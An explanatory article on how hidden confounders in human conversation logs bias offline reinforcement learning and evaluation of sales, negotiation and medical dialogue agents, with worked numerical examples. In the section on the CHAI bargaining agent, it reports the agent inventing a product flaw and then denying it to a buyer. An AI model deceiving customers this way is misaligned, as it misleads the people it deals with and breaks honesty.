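# Hidden confounders in human conversation logs used to train goal-directed dialogue agents

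## What do conversation logs teach a dialogue agent, and what do they leave out?

A goal-directed dialogue agent is a program that talks with a person to achieve a particular result, such as a sale, an agreed price, a repaid debt or a full account of a patient's symptoms. Companies and researchers often train these agents on conversation logs, which are records of earlier dialogues in which people did the same job. A log usually contains the text of each dialogue and some record of how it ended.

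The people in conversation logs acted partly on information that the logs don't record. A salesperson might decide what to say after hearing a customer hesitate, reading an account file or getting an instruction from a manager. When unrecorded information affects both what the speaker says and the outcome, statisticians call it a hidden confounder. It can make an offer look persuasive because sellers made it to customers who were about to buy anyway. Medical records have the same problem. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a good drug can appear to increase the risk of death.

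### Turning transcripts into training data

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. To apply it to conversation logs, designers split each dialogue at every turn by the speaker they want to learn from. The state is the transcript up to that turn, together with background text such as a product description. The action is what the speaker said next, and the reward is based on the sale, price or rating at the end. A call with ten seller turns yields ten training records, each containing a state, an action and what followed.

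The simplest use of these records is imitation. A language model learns to predict the human's next utterance from the conversation so far, without using the outcome. At best, the trained model sells about as well as a typical person in the log.

Offline reinforcement learning does use the outcomes. The term means learning a strategy that maximises reward from a fixed set of past interactions, without trying anything out. Its appeal is practical, because experiments on live customers cost money and patience while the logs already exist. Many offline methods estimate an action value, or Q-value: the expected final outcome if the speaker makes a given move now and follows a given strategy afterwards. A question in the second turn of a negotiation earns nothing by itself, so its value has to come from later turns. The usual recipe, Q-learning, sets

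Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is any reward that arrives at once, s′ is the state after the other person has replied, a′ ranges over the possible next moves, and γ is a number no larger than 1 that discounts later rewards. Training adjusts a neural network until the two sides roughly agree across the whole log. In this way the price at the end of a negotiation passes back, turn by turn, to the remarks that opened it.

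### CHAI, a bargaining agent learned from a log

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used this recipe to build a program that sells second-hand goods. Its log, CraigslistBargain, comes from *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Paid online workers haggled in pairs, one as buyer and one as seller, over 1,402 advertisements from the classified site Craigslist. They produced 6,682 dialogues, which average about nine turns.

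CHAI plays the seller. Its state consists of the advertisement's title and description, the dialogue so far, the current price as a fraction of the list price, and the type of the last response (an ordinary message, a formal offer, an acceptance or a rejection). The reward for a sale is ten times the sale price divided by the list price, so it is 10 at full price and 5 at half price. The reward for a rejection is −20.

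A language model, GPT-2, learns from the transcripts how sellers talk, with every price replaced by a placeholder. After the buyer speaks, this model generates five replies, and a separate procedure generates five prices. A small network, trained on the log to estimate action values, scores all 25 combinations. The program then picks one at random, strongly favoring higher scores, because Verma and colleagues found that always choosing the top one made the conversation monotonous.

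Most of the technical work on CHAI addresses a problem peculiar to offline learning. The value network is trained only on sentences in the log, so it can assign absurdly high scores to others. Taking the maximum over all possible sentences would tend to select those errors. CHAI therefore takes the maximum only over replies that are plausible under the language model. One variant also lowers the scores of moves absent from the data, a technique called conservative Q-learning, and another keeps prices close to the ones people proposed.

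CHAI did well in simulated markets. Against five automated buyers, its conservative variant closed 88.7 percent of negotiations and earned on average 0.67 of the list price, counting failures as zero. The same language model without action values closed 32.9 percent and earned 0.21. The strongest of the earlier agents from He and colleagues closed 80.4 percent and earned 0.66, and the difference in revenue between it and CHAI is well within chance. Sixteen volunteers then negotiated twice with each of three programs and rated them for fluency, coherence, relevance and human likeness. A simpler variant of CHAI totalled 15.84 points out of 20, against 12.84 for the plain language model, but these ratings don't show whether people paid more.

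The sample chats also contain invented facts. While selling a piece of network equipment, CHAI mentions a small scratch on the front, then denies it a few turns later after the buyer has used it to argue for a lower price. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward favours truthfulness. The human sellers weren't held to strict truth either, since He and colleagues had encouraged them to embellish, but they had photographs in front of them.

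### Courtrooms, pharmacies and sales calls

Later projects have moved from paid role-play to records of real work. In *Reward-on-the-Line*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on transcripts of oral argument in 1,608 United States Supreme Court cases from 2010 to 2020. The transcripts came from Oyez, a public archive, and average about 200 turns each. The agent plays a justice questioning an attorney. Its reward for a question is a weighted sum of five quantities. Three measure the question's similarity to the final decision, the laws cited and the object of the case. The other two are the emotional polarity of the attorney's answer and how closely the justice's next remark stays on the same object. Several value networks score candidate questions, and the system uses their level of agreement to rescale the rewards for unfamiliar areas of law.

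Lin and colleagues checked whether the agent's top-ranked question matched the one the justice actually asked. Their method scored 0.75, against 0.71 to 0.73 for four alternatives. No attorney argued before the agent, so these scores measure only how closely its choices resemble the justices' questions. The reward has another weakness, because justices also write the decisions. A justice who already leans one way will tend to ask questions that sound like the eventual opinion, and those questions score highly whether or not they affected the decision.

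Some work described as "offline reinforcement learning" also trains agents to imitate human replies. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) rewarded a reply for being close in meaning to the human one. This is more forgiving than requiring the same words, but it doesn't take into account whether the customer left satisfied.

*Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on recorded conversations in which pharmacists question patients. The public dataset has 2,000 dialogues, and the production data are over a hundred times larger. For every turn, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the facts that the pharmacist went on to obtain. Training rewards the agent for asking about an item on that list, and for stopping when the list is empty. The smaller of the two models improved from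 13 to 41 percent at asking precisely targeted questions, and from 16 to 93 percent at stopping correctly.

Alibaba, where the researchers work, put a larger version into a live service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. Conversations there led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in a parallel service staffed by people. The comparison uses historical figures for the human service, so differences in who used each service, and when, could explain some of the gap. A four-week randomised test compared the larger version with the company's previous model, not with the human service.

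The largest logs come from sales. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) describes Javo, an agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. He counts a conversation as commercial if the customer intended to buy, regardless of who did the selling. Only 17.4 percent of the conversations have a known outcome. Javo first learned by imitation, then from 190,000 pairs of seller turns taken from similar points in different conversations. The preferred turn in each pair "preceded progress", such as a booking, and the other preceded a stall or an exit.

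Tannenbaum then ran a randomised trial, which most of this literature lacks. He randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no agent, Javo, a general-purpose model in the same chat window or, on 20 of the sites, human sellers. Revenue per visitor rose by 10.0 percent compared with no agent (95 percent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9). Among visitors who used the chat, Javo converted 21.6 percent more than the general-purpose model and about as many as the human sellers. Randomisation makes this good evidence about the agent as a whole, but the trial does not establish that the turns marked as preferred caused the progress that followed, since training on so much sales talk could help for other reasons.

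Other developers use logs to build simulated customers or extract strategies. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) builds its training set on 31,000 real business sales dialogues, then improves the agent against a simulated customer, a language model tuned on 10,000 recorded samples. *Everyone is unique* (2026) extracts a list of negotiating strategies from 1,000 conversations between debt collectors and debtors, and *METRO* (2026) also derives strategies from expert transcripts. A list of collectors' strategies records what experienced collectors do, but it doesn't establish whether a given tactic gets debts paid.

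### What followed a move, and what the move would produce

Suppose that sellers in a log sometimes offered free delivery after a customer asked about sizes. The log shows how often the conversations with this offer ended in a sale. This is E[Y | H = h, A = a], the average outcome Y among conversations with recorded history h in which the speaker made move a. The designer of an agent instead needs the sales rate if the agent offered free delivery in every conversation with that history. Statisticians write this as E[Y(a) | H = h], where Y(a), the potential outcome, is the result a conversation would have under move a, whatever the speaker actually did.

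The two numbers agree if sellers with the same recorded history chose between moves roughly at random. They differ if sellers offered delivery when the customer sounded keen. For a whole conversation, the numbers agree under sequential ignorability, the assumption that, given the recorded history, each move is independent of how the conversation would turn out under each possible move. The log cannot confirm this assumption because it never shows how the same conversation would have turned out if the speaker had made a different move.

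Wei and colleagues are among the few builders of goal-directed dialogue agents to discuss this problem. In an appendix, they explain potential outcomes and note that ordinary imitation learning captures correlation, not causation. They write that their own method assumes the expert's successive questions were close to the best available interventions. That assumption is strong, and it does not fully address hidden confounders. An expert may have asked an excellent question because of something outside the text, in which case the agent learns the question but not what prompted it.

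The behaviour policy is the rule by which the logged speakers chose their moves. Usually nobody wrote it down, so a modeller has to estimate it from the log as b(a | h), the probability of move a after history h. It matters a great deal for off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new strategy π would do from data that a different strategy produced. A standard method weights each logged conversation by the product over its turns of π(a | h) / b(a | h). If the new agent would offer free delivery at some turn twice as often as the human sellers did, that offer doubles the conversation's weight. But sellers who listened to the customer's voice followed a rule b(a | h, u), where u is what they heard. Without u, the modeller can recover only an average of that rule, and the weights no longer correct for how the sellers chose when to make an offer.

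Hidden confounding differs from the problem that CHAI's safeguards address, though the two are easy to confuse. Those safeguards deal with moves that are rare in the log, for which the network has too little evidence, and more data would fix that. A confounded move may be very common in the log, and its estimated value can still be wrong. Penalties for unfamiliar moves won't correct this error, and more data of the same kind will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

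Ending a conversation early is an unusual choice because its outcome can be worked out from the log of a conversation that continued. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm tried to sell electricity contracts to its mobile subscribers. Their program reads the transcript and decides only whether the salesperson should hang up. Since a decision to wait doesn't change the call, they could calculate for every recorded call how much time quitting after 60 or 90 seconds would have saved and whether it would have lost a sale. On calls held back for testing, the program would have cut 46 of 128 hours and kept 128 of 132 sales. The projected 33 percent rise in total sales assumes that salespeople would spend the saved time on new calls just like the old ones. If a salesperson did hang up,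 the log doesn't show what would have happened had they continued. The method also can't evaluate different wording, because a different sentence would have drawn a different reply.

### What the speakers knew

Most facts missing from a log are not confounders, because a missing fact confounds only if it affected both the move and the outcome. Manzoor and colleagues found, for instance, that salespeople kept calls shorter near the end of a shift. If the hour changed neither who answered the phone nor how persuasive the salesperson sounded, it could affect the sale only through the decision to end the call, so omitting it would not bias estimates of the value of ending a call.

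The opposite case, in which a fact affects only the outcome, arises when the logged speaker was a program. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained dialogue models on about 45,000 exchanges between people and chatbots. A user's bad day could lower the ratings, but the bots saw only text, so it could affect their replies only through words that the log preserved. The same is true when developers generate the logs with a language model, as in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025). Human speakers can

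 act on information missing from the log, and what they had access to varies from one dataset to the next.

#### Private targets and photographs

In CraigslistBargain, both workers saw the description, the list price and any photographs, which 80.8 percent of the advertisements had. The buyer also received a private target of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the list price. Whether this target is a confounder depends on whether the agent learns from buyers or sellers. The sellers never saw it, so it could influence them only through what the buyer wrote, which is in the log. Omitting it from CHAI's state therefore does not distort the value of a seller's moves.

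Omitting the buyer's target price is a serious problem for an agent that learns from the buyers. A worker whose target is half the list price will open lower than one whose target is 90 percent, and may well end lower too. He and colleagues kept the target with each dialogue and supplied it to their own buyer model. Lin and colleagues, who also trained a buyer on these dialogues, use the target to compute the reward, but they describe the state as the dialogue history plus context such as product details. If that context leaves out the target, the agent will attribute a difference in final price to the opening offer when the workers' instructions caused it.

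The photographs are a more likely problem for CHAI, which received the title and description but no images. A picture of a worn sofa could make a seller concede early and also make the buyer unwilling to pay much. In the text, early concessions would then coincide with low prices, and the action values would overstate how much the concession lowered the price.

#### Databases and customer files

*MultiWOZ* (2018) is a collection of about 10,000 dialogues in which one person plays a tourist with a private goal and another plays a clerk at an information desk. The clerk has a database of hotels, trains and restaurants, and decides what to say after seeing how many entries match. A clerk who finds no matching hotel will apologise or ask for another date, and these conversations are also less likely to end in a booking. Without the database results, the text would make it look as if apologising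 reduces the chance of a booking.

The remedy here is simple because the dataset keeps the query the clerk ran at each turn, as *MultiWOZ-DF* (2022) explains. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (2021) encodes the database results as numbers and passes them to the agent. On the same dataset, however, Sodhi and colleagues define the context for their models as the conversation history, which hides the database again. Because their reward ignores bookings, the harm is instead that the model has to reproduce answers the clerk had looked up.

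Hidden confounders are a more awkward problem in commercial logs. In the customer-service dialogues of *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (2021), the agent uses a name or account number to pull up the customer's account. A real account may show years of late payments or a recent complaint, and the agent can respond to these without mentioning them.

#### Workplace instructions

The same dataset shows how instructions shape what agents do. The agents worked from guidelines that represented an online retailer's internal policies. In one example, a customer wants to extend a subscription. The guidelines tell the agent to ask for the customer's membership level, and because the customer is a guest, the agent has to refuse. Someone reading only the transcript would think the agent was unhelpful, because the guidelines that required the refusal aren't in it.

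An instruction that never changes cannot confound by itself, because it affects every conversation in the same way and so creates no difference for an agent to misinterpret. Confounding can arise when instructions vary with the customer. Suppose a manager tells staff to offer a discount only to people whom the company's records flag as about to leave. Discounts will then precede many cancellations. If the log records neither the flag nor the instruction, an agent will learn to avoid an offer that may have been keeping customers.

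#### Voice, timing and what a transcript flattens

Transcripts leave out how the words were spoken. In *Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Dietrich, Enos and Sen analysed over 3,000 hours of recorded argument and found that the pitch of a justice's voice helped to predict the justice's vote, even after they allowed for other factors. Justices tended to vote against the lawyer to whom they had spoken in a higher pitch. According to ABA Journal's *Want to predict Supreme Court rulings?*, pitch differences alone correctly predicted 57.5 percent of votes, which is not far above a coin toss, and 66.55 percent of case outcomes. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that the voice carried information absent from the words. Their recordings came from Oyez, according to the supporting information for *Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the Supreme Court*. The same archive supplied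 the courtroom agents' transcripts. Pitch probably reveals the justice's leaning, which shapes both the questions and the decision. An agent that reads only the text cannot separate a question's influence from that of the leaning behind it.

Voice causes a second problem, separate from confounding. "I understand" can soothe or insult depending on the speaker's tone, and Chen, Halberstam and colleagues point out in *Attorney Voice and the U.S. Supreme Court* that pitch and intonation may matter even when they don't change what a sentence means. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) notes that when the speakers are human, even a complete transcript may not capture what the listener experienced. The outcome recorded in a log depends on both words and tone, so an agent that copies only the words may not get the same result.

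Timing is easier to keep. The transcripts that Manzoor and colleagues used came from speech-recognition software that timestamps each utterance, so a model could in principle learn the length of a pause, though it could not detect a sigh. Medical transcripts lose information about the patient's condition. *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (2026) examines 439 transcripts of consultations, 245 of them from ear, nose and throat clinics and paired with questionnaires about the patients' own view of their condition. The text revealed that condition only partly, even in conversations meant to elicit symptoms. Some of the missing information was hidden from the doctor too, so it is not a confounder. But a wince that the doctor notices is one, because it changes the questions the doctor asks and is also a sign of the patient's prospects.

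#### Who spoke to whom

Many firms route their most promising customers to their best salespeople. The phrases those salespeople favour will then appear effective, partly because of the customers and partly because of skills that the text does not show. Dataset designers can prevent the bias from customer assignment by pairing people at random. *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019), which follows the CraigslistBargain format, paired buyers and sellers this way. The telecommunications firm studied by Manzoor and colleagues also assigned prospects to its 79 salespeople at random.

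Random assignment does not remove differences between salespeople, whose success rates in that firm ranged from zero to 16.9 percent. If the stronger ones both asked more questions and sounded more trustworthy, a model would attribute the effect of their voices to the questions. The firm's data identify the salesperson on each call, so a modeller can compare calls made by the same person. The data still omit what that person heard in the customer's voice and acted on during a particular call.

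## How does hidden information make the wrong move look good?

Suppose a firm sells subscriptions by phone, and half of the people it calls are ready to buy. The sellers can hear in a customer's voice whether they are ready. The log omits this, because ready and unready customers use the same words until the seller has to choose a move. The seller can push for a close by asking for the order at once, or hold back and answer another question.

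Sellers push with probability 0.8 if the customer is ready and 0.2 if not. Pushing is in fact a mistake with everyone. Ready customers buy 60 percent of the time after a push and 70 percent of the time if the seller holds back. For the others the figures are 10 and 20 percent. On average, 1,000 calls turn out like this:

| Customer | Seller's move | Calls | Sales | Sales rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
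| Ready | Push | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Ready | Hold back | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Not ready | Push | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Not ready | Hold back | 400 | 80 | 0.20 |

The log doesn't record whether customers were ready to buy. Sellers pushed in 500 calls and made 250 sales, and they held back in another 500 and made 150. Pushing therefore appears to raise the sale rate from 30 to 50 percent. The entire difference arises because 80 percent of the customers they pushed were ready to buy, compared with 20 percent of the others.

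An agent that reads only text can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to treat them alike. If it always pushed, it would sell to 35 percent of customers (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1). If it always held back, it would sell to 45 percent. The sellers, who sometimes push and sometimes hold back, sell to 40 percent.

Q-learning on this log gives pushing an action value of 0.50 and holding back a value of 0.30, so the trained agent pushes every customer. The firm expects a sales rate of 50 percent but gets 35 percent, which is lower than the 40 percent its sellers achieved. An agent that imitated the sellers by pushing half of all customers at random would match their rate here, although hidden information causes other problems for imitation.

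The error can also spread to earlier turns. Suppose that just before this point, the seller could have sent the customer to a website that sells to 47 percent of customers across both kinds. That is better than the 45 percent the agent could get by staying on the line and holding back. But Q-learning values an earlier move by the highest action value that follows it, which here is the false 0.50, so the agent would stay on the line. It would do so even if sellers had sent customers to the website at random and the log contained an accurate estimate of the website's sales rate.

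### A formula for the gap

The gap between what followed a move and what the move would produce has a simple general form. Write U for the hidden fact, b(a | h, u) for the probability that a speaker who knows it makes move a after history h, and m(a, h, u) for the average outcome that move a would produce in such conversations. Then

E[Y | H = h, A = a] − E[Y(a) | H = h] = Cov( b(a | h, U), m(a, h, U) | H = h ) / b(a | h).

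The covariance on the right measures whether the speakers favoured the move in conversations that would have gone well anyway. It arises because the logged average on the left uses the share of ready customers among those who received the move, while the average the designer needs uses their share among all customers with that history. By Bayes' rule, the first share equals the second multiplied by b(a | h, u) / b(a | h), so subtracting one average from the other leaves the covariance.

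In the sales example, the probability of a push is 0.3 above its mean for ready customers, and the sales rate after a push is 0.25 above its mean. For the other customers, both are below their means by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Dividing by the overall push rate of 0.5 gives 0.15, the difference between the logged sales rate after a push (0.50) and the true rate (0.35). The same calculation for holding back gives −0.15. The logs thus overstate the sales rate for pushing and understate it for holding back, so a comparison of the two moves is off by 0.30, which turns a true loss of 0.10 from pushing into an apparent gain of 0.20.

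Regression textbooks call a related result omitted-variable bias. In *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the bias depends on how strongly the missing variable relates to the outcome and how much its average differs between the groups, after adjusting for the recorded variables. In the sales example, readiness adds 0.5 to the chance of a sale, and the share of ready customers differs by 0.6 between pushed and unpushed calls, so the product is again 0.30.

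A hidden fact can strongly affect both the move and the outcome without causing bias, provided the two effects are uncorrelated. *Long Story Short* (2021) gives an extreme example in which one hidden variable explains all the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome. Leaving it out causes no bias because the treatment follows the variable and the outcome follows its square. For instance, sellers might push more with more talkative customers, while the quietest and the most talkative customers both buy more than those in between. Designers can't assume the effects will be uncorrelated, especially when the sellers' job is to judge who will buy.

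### What sequential ignorability requires

The covariance is zero whatever the outcomes look like if the speaker's choice does not depend on U once the history is known. For a conversation of T turns, sequential ignorability requires that

Y(a₁, …, a_T) ⊥ A_t | H_t, for every turn t and every sequence of moves a₁, …, a_T,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, state it for the other person's later replies as well as for the final outcome. Taufiq (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, puts it more plainly: the decision-maker chooses each action only from information in the dataset, plus perhaps some unrelated randomness such as a coin toss.

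The sales log fails this test. If the sellers had held back in the calls where they pushed, they would have sold to 60 percent of those customers. In the calls where they did hold back, they sold to 30 percent. Knowing the seller's move therefore helps predict how the call would have gone under a different move, which violates independence. Recording readiness in the log would solve the problem. Among ready customers, chance would determine which ones the seller pushed, and the log would correctly show that pushing lowers the sales rate by ten percentage points.

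Speakers can behave predictably and still satisfy the assumption of no hidden confounding. A seller may nearly always push after the customer asks about the price, but that question is in the transcript, so it isn't a hidden confounder. To compare moves, though, speakers must sometimes have made each one after the same recorded history, a requirement called positivity.

According to Namkoong and colleagues, most off-policy evaluation methods assume sequential ignorability, often implicitly. They consider this assumption almost always false for observational data whose decision rule is unknown. Human conversation logs fit that description well.

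### A larger log gives the same wrong answer

From 1,000 calls, a statistician would estimate that pushing raises the sales rate by 20 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 26. A million calls would narrow the interval to between 19.8 and 20.2. Both intervals miss the true effect, which is −10 points, because they account only for the error from having a limited number of calls.

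No analysis of the same columns could show which move is better either, because very different circumstances could produce an identical log. If all customers were alike, sellers tossed a coin to decide whether to push, and pushing sold to 50 percent of customers while holding back sold to 30 percent, the log would again contain equal numbers of pushes and non-pushes, with the same sales rates. The agent should then always push, although in the original example it should never do so. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the log, such as a limit on how much the customer's voice could have swayed the sellers.

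Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, use a pair of worlds like these to define a separate kind of uncertainty. They split the variance of an estimated action value into the randomness of outcomes, the error from limited data, and the disagreement among all the worlds that fit the data equally well. They call this last part delphic uncertainty, after Delphi's ambiguous oracle, and it remains even with infinite data. In their simulation of patients with sepsis, where the hidden confounder was diabetes, the estimated delphic uncertainty did not fall as the dataset grew, but rose when the simulated doctors relied more heavily on that hidden diagnosis.

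Hidden information causes larger errors in long conversations because small biases multiply. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a case in which the seller's moves have no effect. Half the customers will buy whatever the seller does, half never will, and sellers push slightly more often with the buyers. Suppose that at every turn they push with probability 0.55 if the customer is a buyer and 0.45 otherwise. Among customers pushed once, 55 percent are buyers, which is a modest error. Each further push multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, so among customers pushed ten times in a row, 88 percent are buyers. An analyst with unlimited data would conclude that pushing ten times in a row sells to 88 percent of customers, when the true rate is 50 percent with or without pushing.

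### Why penalties for rare moves don't help

Modern offline methods guard against estimates based on little data, but not against hidden confounding. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names distribution shift and limited coverage as the two problems that led researchers to the principle of pessimism. Distribution shift arises when the new strategy makes different moves from the logged speakers and so reaches situations that the log barely covers. A pessimistic method, such as the conservative variant of Verma and colleagues' bargaining agent, lowers a move's estimated value more when the estimate is more uncertain.

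A simple version subtracts c/√n from a move's estimated value, where n is the number of times the move occurs after a given history and c sets the strength of the penalty. In the sales log, both moves occur 500 times, so the method subtracts the same amount from 0.50 and 0.30 and still recommends pushing. Coverage is also excellent by theorists' usual standard, the concentrability coefficient, which Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a measure of how well the data cover the situations that the new strategy would reach. Always pushing makes the push twice as common as it was in the log, so the coefficient is 2. Coverage becomes a problem when the coefficient is very large or infinite.

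Pessimism can even penalize the better move more heavily. If 80 percent of customers were ready to buy, and sellers otherwise behaved as before, they would push in 68 percent of calls. Holding back would then be rarer and receive the larger penalty, even though it would still sell more.

Pace and colleagues tested this on the records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays. They removed up to 14 facts that had influenced the doctors, such as age and diagnosis, and trained several methods to choose treatments from what remained. They then used the removed facts to estimate how well each strategy would do. With nothing removed, conservative Q-learning scored 68.2 and plain imitation 65.4. With all 14 facts removed, they scored 59.3 and 59.6, so learning from outcomes no longer had an advantage. Scores would have fallen somewhat even without confounding, because having less information about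 a patient makes it harder to choose the right treatment. But a version of conservative Q-learning with an extra penalty for delphic uncertainty scored 62.2 on the same reduced records, which suggests that confounding caused some of the loss.

Recent theoretical work treats distribution shift and confounding separately. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) uses pessimism to handle distribution shift and a different method, based on additional observed variables, to handle confounding. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, first correct for confounding and then apply pessimism to the remaining statistical uncertainty. Both approaches need information that an ordinary sales log may not contain.

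### The same log approves the bad strategy

A careful firm would evaluate the agent before letting it talk to customers, and could do so with off-policy evaluation, which reweights the logged calls. The sellers pushed in half of all calls, so for a strategy of always pushing, every pushed call gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and every other call a weight of zero. The 250 sales from pushed calls count as 500, and the estimated sales rate is 500/1,000 = 0.50. The same method gives 0.30 for always holding back. The evaluation ranks the pushy agent first, the sellers second and the patient agent last, which is the reverse of the true order.

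The method would work with the right weights, but calculating them requires knowing which customers were ready, and the log doesn't record that. An evaluator who knew would weight pushed calls with ready customers by 1/0.8 and pushed calls with the others by 1/0.2. The 240 sales to ready customers would then count as 300 and the 10 sales to the others as 50, for a sales rate of 0.35.

Evaluators can also predict outcomes with a model instead of reweighting calls, but a model trained on this log will predict a 50 percent sales rate after a push. "Doubly robust" methods combine predictions with weights and remain accurate if either one is right. Here both are wrong because neither accounts for the voices the sellers heard. Namkoong and colleagues make the general point that neither the outcome model nor the weights can correct for a hidden confounder. Testing on held-out calls doesn't help,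 since the sellers in those calls listened to voices too.

Routine checks will not detect the confounding. One common check is whether the weights average 1. In the sales log they do, because 500 of the 1,000 calls have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) proves that the average is 1 for any strategy when the evaluator estimates the weights from the log and ignores the confounder. The check can find faulty records of the speakers' probabilities, but here the probabilities correctly summarize the log.

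#### Two evaluators built for dialogue

*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduces ENIGMA, a method for predicting how people would rate a dialogue agent without asking them to talk to it. The paper describes ENIGMA as "agnostic to the behavior policies", meaning that it doesn't need to know or estimate the probabilities with which the logged speakers chose their moves. It directly estimates how much more often each combination of transcript and reply would occur under the new agent than in the log. For a push in the sales example, that ratio is 2, so ENIGMA would give the same 0.50 as the older method. Not needing the sellers' probabilities doesn't protect the estimate if the sellers acted on something outside the transcript.

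To test ENIGMA, Jiang and colleagues trained 24 agents to sell airline tickets and had 20 volunteers talk to each of them five times. They then predicted every agent's scores from conversations with the other 23. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.96 with the real scores, against 0.73 for a method in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. The researchers avoided human sellers because they almost always booked the right ticket, so their conversations would cover few of the mistakes that programs make. But this choice also removed the human sellers' private knowledge, so the high correlation is weak evidence of how ENIGMA would do on a log of human sales calls.

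Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on the human conversations in MultiWOZ to estimate the chance that a dialogue would succeed if a given system took over from the clerk at the information desk. The network's listed inputs are the user's words, a summary of the user's requests so far and the user's goal, but not the clerks' database results. The goal may partly make up for the missing results, since an unusual request is less likely to have a match.

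The method includes the kind of pessimism described above. It makes several predictions, each with parts of the network randomly switched off, and keeps the lowest. Lubis and colleagues compared its scores for four systems with paid users' reports of success and found a correlation of 0.76. The standard automatic measures did far worse, and two of them ranked the systems roughly in reverse, but four systems are very few. The method also gave scores of 52.45 and 51.76, with margins of error of only 0.02 and 0.03, to two systems with which users succeeded 91 and 63 percent of the time. Confounding is only one possible reason for the mismatch, but the small margins again show that an estimate can be precise without being close to what users experience.

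### When a model wrote the log

Now suppose the sellers are replaced by a language model that reads only the transcript and pushes half the time. It can't hear who is ready, so in 1,000 calls it pushes, on average, 250 ready customers and 250 others. It makes 150 + 25 = 175 sales to them, a rate of 0.35. Among the 500 customers it doesn't push, it makes 175 + 50 = 225 sales, a rate of 0.45. The log now shows the true effect of each move, even though readiness is still missing from the log and affects the outcome as much as before.

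The result holds for any model whose whole input is in the log. A language model uses its input to compute a probability for each possible reply, then picks one with a random number generator. Given the input, the move depends only on the random number, which has no connection to the customer. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) states more generally that ignorability holds whenever the data include every variable used to choose the action. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), it holds "by construction", because the designer of the system sets the probabilities. These guarantees don't depend on how well anyone understands the customers, whereas with human speakers the designer has to argue that nothing important is missing from the data.

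A model can also supply the exact probability of each reply, so evaluators don't have to estimate the weights. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) relies on records of an algorithm's internal randomisation, which studies of human decisions lack. Developers who collect conversations from their own deployed model and train the next version on them, as in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), are in a much better position than those who start from human sales calls. They still need positivity, because a model that always picks its most probable reply satisfies ignorability but produces no data on what other replies would have done.

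The guarantee fails when the model's input contains something that the log doesn't, and this can happen in many ways in commercial systems. A firm might add a line such as "this customer has complained twice" to the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) but save only the visible messages. The model would then act on information missing from the log, as a human agent does after reading a customer file. Search results, account look-ups and notes from earlier conversations can have the same effect if they aren't saved. Namkoong and colleagues point out that even in automated systems at technology firms, decisions often depend on features that nobody logged.

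When people intervene in the model's conversations, their knowledge affects the log again. If a supervisor rewrites some of the model's drafts after listening to the call, the logged messages depend on what the supervisor heard. Keeping both the original drafts and the edited messages would at least show where this happened. The same problem arises if staff take over difficult conversations and the log doesn't mark the change of speaker.

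Shortening the stored conversation history can create a hidden confounder. Suppose a model was given forty messages, but the log keeps only the last ten. If the customer mentioned a tight budget in the third message, the budget influenced both the model's offer and the sale, but it is missing from the log. Logging more messages than the model was given is harmless, because the extra text did not influence the model's choice.

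An analyst can also introduce hidden confounding by summarising the conversation. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a language-model health coach that could search the web, run code on a user's fitness data or send email. Seven students rated 280 of its replies. To evaluate other strategies, the researchers estimated the coach's probability of using a tool from features of the turn and the user. On their combined measure, always using a tool scored 0.304 and never using one scored 0.044, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. The coach had responded to the user's actual words. If it used tools for questions that were harder or easier to answer satisfactorily in ways not captured by those features, the comparison is confounded, even though a program made every choice.

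Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created such a mismatch in the video game Pong. An expert program that saw the whole screen produced the data, and a second program had to learn from a version that hid the opponent. The expert tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner and couldn't reach it, so central shots looked better to the learner than they were. Standard Q-learning failed to learn an effective strategy. The restricted view was part of the difficulty, since a program that practised with the opponent hidden but without the expert's data also failed. But Li and colleagues report that adding the expert's games made learning worse, even though the expert played almost perfectly.

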